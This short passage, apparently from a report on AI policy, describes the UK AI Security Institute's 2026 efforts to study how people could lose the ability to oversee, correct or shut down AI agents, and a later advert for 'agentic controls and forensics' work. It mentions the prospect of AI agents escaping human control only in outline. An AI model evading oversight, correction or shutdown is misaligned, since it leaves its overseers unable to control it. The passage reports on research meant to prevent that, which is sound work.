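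Early in 2026 the Institute was also building a team to study how people could lose the ability to oversee, correct or shut down AI agents, and what could prevent it. AISI explained that risk models for agents were far less developed than those for cyber-attacks or chemical and biological weapons. It had by then been testing for loss of control for about two years. By August another advert, AISI's *Expression of Interest*, was seeking people to work on "agentic controls and forensics". It is unclear whether they would form a separate team.
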